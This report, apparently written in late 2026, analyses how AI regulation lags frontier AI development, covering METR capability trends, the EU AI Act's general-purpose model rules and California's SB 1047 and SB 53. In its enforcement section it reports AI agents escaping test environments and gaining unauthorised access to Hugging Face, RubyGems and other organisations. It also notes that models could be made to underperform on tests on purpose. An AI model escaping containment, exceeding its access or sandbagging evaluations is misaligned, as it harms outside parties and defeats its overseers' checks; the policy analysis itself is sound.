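# The pacing problem in AI regulation and how long developers' internal governance stays decisive

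## The pacing problem and what it means for a rule to bind

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the laws and institutions that govern it can adapt. Scholars of law and technology developed the idea in work on biotechnology, nanotechnology and the internet. Writers on AI policy have since applied it to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers release new frontier models every few months. A statute usually takes years to write, and more time passes before any regulator can punish a company for breaking it.

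Until then, a company's internal governance (its board, its owners' votes, its safety policies and the people with authority to stop a release) determines what it tests for, when it releases a model and whether it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. So the pacing problem makes the ownership and control of AI companies important. One could set ownership aside by assuming that it will matter much less once regulation binds. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on when regulation starts to bind and what irreversible steps the company has taken by then.

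### Collingridge's dilemma and the 2011 volume

David Collingridge described an earlier form of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) restates his dilemma, a government can still intervene in a technology's early stages but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and costly to change.

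This claim is at least as much about information as about speed. A legislature that worked twice as fast would avoid the second half of the dilemma but face the first, because it would be writing rules for effects it could not yet see. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bind for general-purpose AI as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm.

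*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the fullest early treatment of the pacing problem, puts more weight on speed. It collects chapters by lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his own chapter, Gary Marchant documents decades of exponential growth in computing power, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, and gives evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. If he is right about both, the gap would keep widening even if technology only kept advancing at its current rate.

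Marchant also describes a problem that has little to do with speed: legislators write laws as if the world won't change. In American air pollution law, for example, Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, while also requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. The statute didn't say what would happen to the duties when the standard changed, and enforcing them unaltered would then have been absurd. (AI rules that depend on a fixed amount of computing power have aged in a similar way.) His remedies include sunset clauses, compulsory periodic reviews, faster rule-making and rules framed as principles.

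Ten years later Marchant had moved further from statutes. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argued for "soft law", such as guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that no court enforces directly. As part of his case, he recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. But his evidence also shows a weakness in soft law. He and a colleague compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that the programme delivered what it promised. The soft-law programmes that worked best had some indirect means of enforcement. For example, leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who ignore the field's standards.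 It is not obvious who could enforce standards in a similar way on a company that can release a model on its own website.

### Objections

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in a 2007 article on "recurring dilemmas" that the complaint that law lags behind technology combines several different problems. New conduct may call for a special rule, or it may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it. An existing rule may also turn out to cover too much or too little, or may no longer serve a purpose. Courts routinely settle doubts about how an old rule applies, without a new statute and often with little difficulty. On her approach, a person who says the law has fallen behind ought to be able to name the conduct and the rule it escapes. That requirement is useful and weakens many general complaints about lag, but not all of them. If the law lacks a duty to test a model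 before release, or a power to stop the release, reinterpreting existing rules is unlikely to supply it.

A related objection is that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, as they do to other companies, without any AI statute. General law can also give softer norms legal force. Marchant told Carnegie Council readers that once a set of principles is well established in an industry, courts can hold a company liable for damage that results from ignoring them, and insurers can refuse to cover firms that do.

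How far this closes the gap depends on the decision. Liability applies after the damage is done, and only if a claimant can prove who caused what. The prospect of paying damages may be enough to dissuade a cautious company from a careless release, but the company needs nobody's permission beforehand. Liability is also weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. General law may well be decisive for everyday injuries caused by chatbots, but it is one of several considerations that a company's managers weigh when deciding whether to train or release a model with dangerous capabilities.

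In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European experts on the dispute using a policy Delphi. This method surveys people in repeated rounds to map their disagreements, whereas an ordinary Delphi seeks consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 different people took part in total. Respondents rated statements on five-point scales for probability, desirability or importance, and explained their answers in writing.

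Most respondents (81%) thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would be too fast for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps, and 86% called that outcome undesirable. They were more divided over whether the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, would prove future-proof as general-purpose systems grew more capable: 34% thought it likely or very likely, 24% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 43% were in the middle. One respondent rejected the premise that regulation necessarily trails innovation, calling it "an old argument and not universally true". This person argued that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law are both technology-neutral, and that the job of regulation is to set out the values that new technologies must meet.

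The panel was small, so each first-round respondent accounted for four or five percentage points, and it included only two people from industry in that round and one in the next. The survey also predates most of the AI Act's life. The 81% is therefore better evidence of what people close to European policy expected in 2024 than of how fast law moves. The more interesting result came in the second round, when respondents rated ways to keep the Act up to date. Resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84% calling them important. Technology-neutral definitions scored well below that, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new products) came last. Several respondents pointed to ChatGPT, which they considered hard to square with data protection law that had been in force for years. If they are right, the delay in that case was in enforcing a law that already applied.

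### Five dates in the life of a rule

Measuring only up to a law's passage misses that kind of lag. A rule has at least five distinct dates: when someone with the power to start the process proposes it, when a legislature enacts it, when its duties begin to apply, when an authority gains the power to enforce those duties, and when that authority imposes the first penalty. The enforcement power may begin later than the duties, and the authority may never impose a penalty.

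In this report, a rule binds when it already applies, an authority can enforce it, and a breach carries a penalty. It starts to bind on the date the last of these conditions is met. A rule can bind before anyone has been penalized under it, but the first penalty is evidence of how seriously a company should take these conditions.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, uses a different endpoint. Writing about robots, he measures the lag from a visible change in deployment to a substantive response. He helpfully excludes public statements and preliminary consultations, but he counts the opening of a formal regulatory review. That endpoint is too early for the question of who decides, because a company deciding about a release next week can ignore a review that has only just opened.

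The AI Act shows how much the choice matters. According to Liu, the current schedule applies the Act generally from 2 August 2026, its duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and its duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2028. The table gives the lag from three possible starting points, in rounded months.

| Clock starts at | Adoption (June 2024) | General application (August 2026) | Listed high-risk uses (December 2027) | High-risk AI in regulated products (August 2028) |
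|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 38 | 63 | 79 | 87 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 18 | 44 | 60 | 68 |
| Adoption, June 2024 | 0 | 26 | 42 | 50 |

The same statute was 18 months late or 87 months late, depending on how the delay is measured. A defender of European law could even call it early, because the Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and only the later columns are relevant to what a company could be punished for.

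The starting event is also a choice. ChatGPT's release is convenient because its date is well known. But a capability exists inside a laboratory before the public sees it, and measuring from that point would give a longer lag. Measuring from the first documented harm would usually give a shorter lag.

One fair objection to measuring to the binding date is that rules have effects before they bind. Companies hire compliance staff in advance. Andrew Askland, in the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, notes that people settle disputes knowing that legal action would otherwise follow, and Marchant observes that firms often follow guidelines to keep governments from moving on to formal regulation. Rules therefore have some influence during the months in the table, but each company decides how much weight to give a rule that nobody can yet enforce, and boards may well decide differently.

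### The speed of the other side

An 18-month delay does harm only if the technology changes in the meantime. The most widely used measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% probability of success. It measures difficulty in human working time, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

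When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the long-run trend was one doubling every six or seven months. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) estimated a roughly sixfold increase over the following nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures, from November: a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours.

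With a doubling time in hand, a legal delay converts into a change in capability:

number of doublings = delay ÷ doubling time

growth factor = 2 raised to the number of doublings

Suppose a law passes today and binds in 18 months. If the time horizon of AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times before the law binds. The models then on the market will have a time horizon 32 times as long as that of the models the law's drafters knew. Starting from 27 hours, that is 864 hours, or a little over five months of full-time human work.

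The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the same delay gives about a sixfold increase. Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put the increase anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so 10% is a reasonable margin to consider. The horizons themselves were much less certain, with one plausible systematic error shifting them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 32-fold increase is therefore more reliable than the 864-hour figure, provided the trend continues, which no reanalysis of past data can establish.

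A 32-fold increase in the time horizon also does not mean a 32-fold increase in anything a legislator cares about. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Outside that range, he found that difficulty rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time people take, so the warning applies most to the early part of the trend. METR points out that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates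 based on the METR trend with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google observed in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

The time horizon is an even weaker guide to danger. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. They include cybersecurity tasks, so the measure has some bearing on harm. But whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon depends on its knowledge of biology and the safeguards around it, and a software time horizon measures neither. The 50% mark also doesn't correspond to a threshold of risk. An attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in a hundred attempts, while some harms require long chains of steps that all have to work. Judgment also seems to be improving less than coding. Newsroom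 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Legislators can use the formula to estimate how far one kind of capability advances during a legal delay, but they have to find out separately how that affects the risk.

It is disputed whether AI development is accelerating because AI now helps to build AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in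 the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are in tension, but both could be true, since an interview is less precise than a measured finding and AI could contribute a good deal to a steady rate of progress. At a rival company, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had nearly doubled in speed. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

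The pacing problem exists whether or not the doubling time is getting shorter. Growth with a constant doubling time is already exponential, and a legislature with a constant 18-month delay would face the same five doublings every time it acted. If the doubling time shortened, it would face six or seven.

### Choices that outlast the delay

Some of the decisions a company makes while a rule is delayed are hard to reverse afterwards, for different reasons. If every decision could be reversed, the only harm from the delay would be the harm done before the rule took effect.

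Some actions cannot physically be undone. The clearest case in AI is publishing a model's weights. Once outsiders have downloaded the files, they can copy and modify them, and an order against the developer does not affect those copies. A later rule can stop the next publication, but no penalty, however heavy, can recall weights that have already been downloaded.

Other decisions can be reversed in principle, but only with more disruption than anyone will accept. Askland calls this lock-in, which happens when people connect a technology to other economic and technical systems until significant change becomes difficult or impossible. Allenby's chapter in the same volume uses the railway as its example of a technology that remade the institutions around it. A comment on chatbots in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues made the same point, that a market may settle into an unsafe equilibrium while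 legislators wait to see how people use the product. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems in early 2026. A regulator could legally order such a product off the market, but the disruption would grow with every school and hospital that comes to rely on it. A company's choice can therefore become practically irreversible over time without the company doing anything further.

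A third kind of decision is one that a company can reverse by changing its own policy, but only after its rivals have copied it. Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from two months to two weeks in order to release first, and its competitors follow. The developer can restore the two months, but it would then release six weeks behind everyone else, and its competitors would still test for only two weeks. A late rule can help a great deal here, arguably more than the company reversing its own policy, because a law can change the practice of all the rivals at once. The subtler danger is that legislators will treat the copied practice as normal and write it into the rule.

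### "Once regulation binds"

The premise is that from some date on, binding rules will settle the important decisions at every frontier developer, so it will make little difference whether a founder with a majority of the votes or a board with a public mission is in charge. For this to be true of a given decision, a rule must cover it, and must apply and be enforceable on the day the company makes it, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from a breach. Earlier choices must also have left something for the rule to govern. If any of these conditions fails, the operative constraint, meaning whatever would in fact stop or change the decision, lies elsewhere, perhaps with insurers or customers, and very often with the company's own board and owners. The premise assumes a single date, but the conditions can be met in different years for different decisions, and they can never be met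 for the publication of weights that people have already downloaded.

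## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, 63 months after it first proposed the Act. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. The chapter still leaves most decisions about training and releasing a model to the developer.

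### A chapter missing from the proposal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use. Software that helps police judge whether someone will reoffend was high-risk, for instance, so its provider would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data and assess the system's conformity before selling it. A model with no particular use did not fit this scheme. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still arguing about whether to cover the most capable models, which companies lobbied to exclude, in the final weeks of talks in December 2023.

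The complaint about lag meets Bennett Moses's test here, because one can name both the conduct (releasing a model that can do many things) and the rule that did not cover it (duties that depend on an intended use). Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release, and most of the delay came after that agreement. A year is quick for a legislature that has to reconcile 27 governments and a parliament.

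| Stage | Months since the proposal (April 2021) | Months since ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree on the text, December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force, August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties apply to new general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| The Commission can fine, August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| Duties apply to older models, August 2027 | 75 | 56 |

Redrafting therefore took a little over a quarter of the 44 months between ChatGPT and the first power to fine. The other 32 months consisted of eight months of formalities and two one-year waiting periods that legislators deliberately wrote into the Act. During the second waiting period, providers had to comply but the Commission could not penalise them for failing to. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during that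 year, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, recalls the office's approach as very cooperative.

A year like that is defensible, since a new office has to hire people and learn what it is supervising. But at METR's recent doubling time, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and even at the older, slower rate they would more than triple.

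Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text, which gives models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 even longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Two models released a week apart, on either side of the 2025 date, could therefore face the same duties two years apart, so a developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 had a reason to release it quickly. The delay probably matters little for models that a company runs on its own servers, because developers replace them every few months and few customers will still use a mid-2025 model in late 2027. It matters more for downloadable models, because in August 2027 the developer can complete the paperwork but can't add a safeguard to the copies that outsiders are still using.

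### Duties, fines and what they leave open

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

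Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms it has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the criterion or will meet it, under Article 52, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces. *Article 55* then requires the provider to:

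- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using it
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Fines are capped at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under *Art. 101 AI Act*, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent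 company, and notes that the maximum is higher under the EU's data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act (6%). Basing the cap on the preceding year's turnover also creates a small pacing problem, because 3% of that turnover is only 1% of the current year's for a company whose revenue has tripled in a year.

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. For a company that sells access to a model, losing the European market could well cost more than the fine.

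Under these rules, a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. It can notify the Commission, finish its own evaluation and release the model the same day. It decides how large a model to train, how long to test it, and whether to sell access or publish the weights. It also makes the first judgment about how much risk is tolerable after mitigation, because the rules require mitigation but set no numerical limit on the risk that remains. The Commission may later find that judgment inadequate, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But the Commission would be reviewing a decision the company's managers had already made, and it would rely largely on evidence from the company.

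### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, to make these broad terms more specific. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory to that chapter writes its own safety framework, including its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and sends it to the AI Office. According to the summary in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), signatories also promise to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

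According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

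His complaint about scope has some basis. *Article 55* does not mention outside evaluators, for example, while the Code calls for them in many cases. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to assess. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. But a company that does not sign has to show what *Article 55* calls "alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission to assess them, which does not seem more certain.

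Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing to sign the Code, but its management decided for itself how to meet the duties. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes. I would be wary of attributing the refusal to founder control on the basis of this case alone, since Microsoft and Amazon also have no public mission in their charters and both signed.

### The compute threshold

*Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are the elementary sums a computer does. Developers can estimate the figure before they start. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

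training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. During training, each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much data crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

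Compute is an attractive measure because a company knows the number in advance and would struggle to hide it, since large training runs need conspicuous amounts of chips and electricity. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about but easier to manipulate. Leicht warns in *A Moving Target* that developers could train towards a test, or make a model underperform on purpose to stay outside a rule.

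However, the count leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. Reasoning models improve their answers by generating long stretches of intermediate working, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters produces 50,000 tokens of working instead of 500, it uses a hundred times as much computation on the answer, but its training total doesn't change. If that model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, its total would be 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, no matter how much computation it later used to answer.

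Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run, is a less clear-cut case. Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release count towards the total, although Caputo thinks the wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Even a complete count would weight all operations equally, while a modest amount of well-targeted post-training can improve a model more than the same amount of computation in a longer initial run.

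Caputo was writing in January 2025, when reports suggested that ever larger initial training runs were ceasing to bring worthwhile gains. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, but that more computation in the initial run still helped. The most capable models are therefore probably still well above the 10^25 threshold. The threshold works worst for models close to it, where an efficient model with strong reasoning can fall below it and a large, mediocre one can exceed it.

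The Act has ways to correct both errors. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must also update the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which avoid the full legislative procedure and take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is close to the adaptive rule-making that Marchant recommended in 2011. But someone has to notice that a model is in the wrong category, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25.

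### The postponed high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, the part that dates from 2021. Many of these rules were due to apply six days later. The Omnibus delayed the rules for listed uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The dates for the general-purpose duties did not change. The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps and extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own models.

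The main official reasons for the delay, given in the regulation's recitals, are that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs considerably without making the rules effective. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to when the standards were ready, with a final deadline, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

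In November 2025, when the Commission was preparing its wider package of changes to digital law, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the package a historic rollback of digital rights. They object to delay because people whom AI systems assess for jobs, benefits or asylum go without the promised protections while companies keep selling the systems. Both sides have a point, since a company can't follow a standard that nobody has written, but public bodies missed their own deadlines and the people affected bear the consequences.

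The sixteen-month delay also means that more high-risk systems may never have to comply with the duties. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

The EU can legislate quickly. The Omnibus went from proposal to force in about eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. Lawmakers evidently moved faster because unworkable duties were due to begin on a fixed date.

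### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) described requests to dozens of companies. The requests covered how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

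Under Article 91, a request of this kind must set a deadline and state the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it does not change what a company may release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the Commission's separate demands for training-data summaries a necessary first step, but wrote that information requests alone would not enforce the Act.

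The Commission's language has been stronger than its measures. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), based on an AFP dispatch, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to details relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The same article says the AI Office had found the companies'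 voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. This may not have been a second round of requests, since Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, listed the same topics as the August requests.

By early December 2026, no fine under the general-purpose rules had become public, nor had any order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the absence of a fine is still weak evidence about whether the Commission will impose one.

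In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Act required a report, and Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI did not submit one. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring it.

Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed, because they happened during testing. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *Article 55* partly supports this, since it refers to risks from development as well as from release. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco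 Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when something goes on sale. Withdrawal and recall are also poorly suited to a model that is not yet on the market. If the narrower reading prevails, a developer's own staff will decide how to contain an unreleased model during its most dangerous tests, and the AI Office will be able to act only once the model is on the European market.

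## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 began to bind the largest AI developers on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could fine anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. It was the first American statute written for frontier developers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. All three mainly require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, which is its written policy on dangerous capabilities. California's legislature passed a much stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

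### SB 1047 and the veto

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. That compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer would not have been allowed to release the model.

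Under that prohibition, a court, not the company, would have made the final decision on what was unreasonable. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, which could in principle have stopped a release in advance. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations, but only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to escape liability.

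The standard was weaker than it looks, though, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared the developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If all the leading laboratories had cut their safety testing to two weeks, a testing period that short would have looked more reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that the concerns behind it were hypothetical, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless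 of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress failed to act.

The objection about high-risk settings implies regulating by intended use, which had already proved a poor fit for general-purpose models in the EU. The objection about size is stronger, but the law Newsom signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so it leaves out more of the small developers he had worried about. The two bills cover much the same leading companies and differ mainly in what they require.

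### SB 53

After the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims and learn enough to write better rules later. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that the bill at that stage still included annual independent audits, starting in 2030, but the version Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 has none.

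GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is clearer than the EU's wording. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

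A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year
- include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments in its transparency reports
- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months
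- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and pass those concerns to its officers and directors every quarter.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and face no fine for breaching its reporting duties.

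The most important clause requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. In California, breaking a published commitment used to be embarrassing and is now a violation of state law. But the company writes the framework itself, and although it must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance, the Act sets no minimum for any of them. A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis also pointed out that the Act doesn't prescribe particular standards. The company can change its framework too, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On the face of the text, it could therefore weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change afterwards.

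Other clauses do impose an outside standard, but they concern information. The state sets the list of subjects and the reporting deadline. It also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and from retaliating against safety staff who report a danger.

To get SB 53 passed, Wiener gave up SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the audits and the power to seek an injunction against a release. The reporting deadline went from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers among all employees and contractors, whereas SB 53's new protections cover only staff responsible for critical safety risks (California's general whistleblower law still protects the rest). Wiener also gave up a provision that matters for the pacing problem, under which a state agency would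 have updated the compute threshold every year by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend a new definition, which the legislature has to pass.

### New York and Illinois

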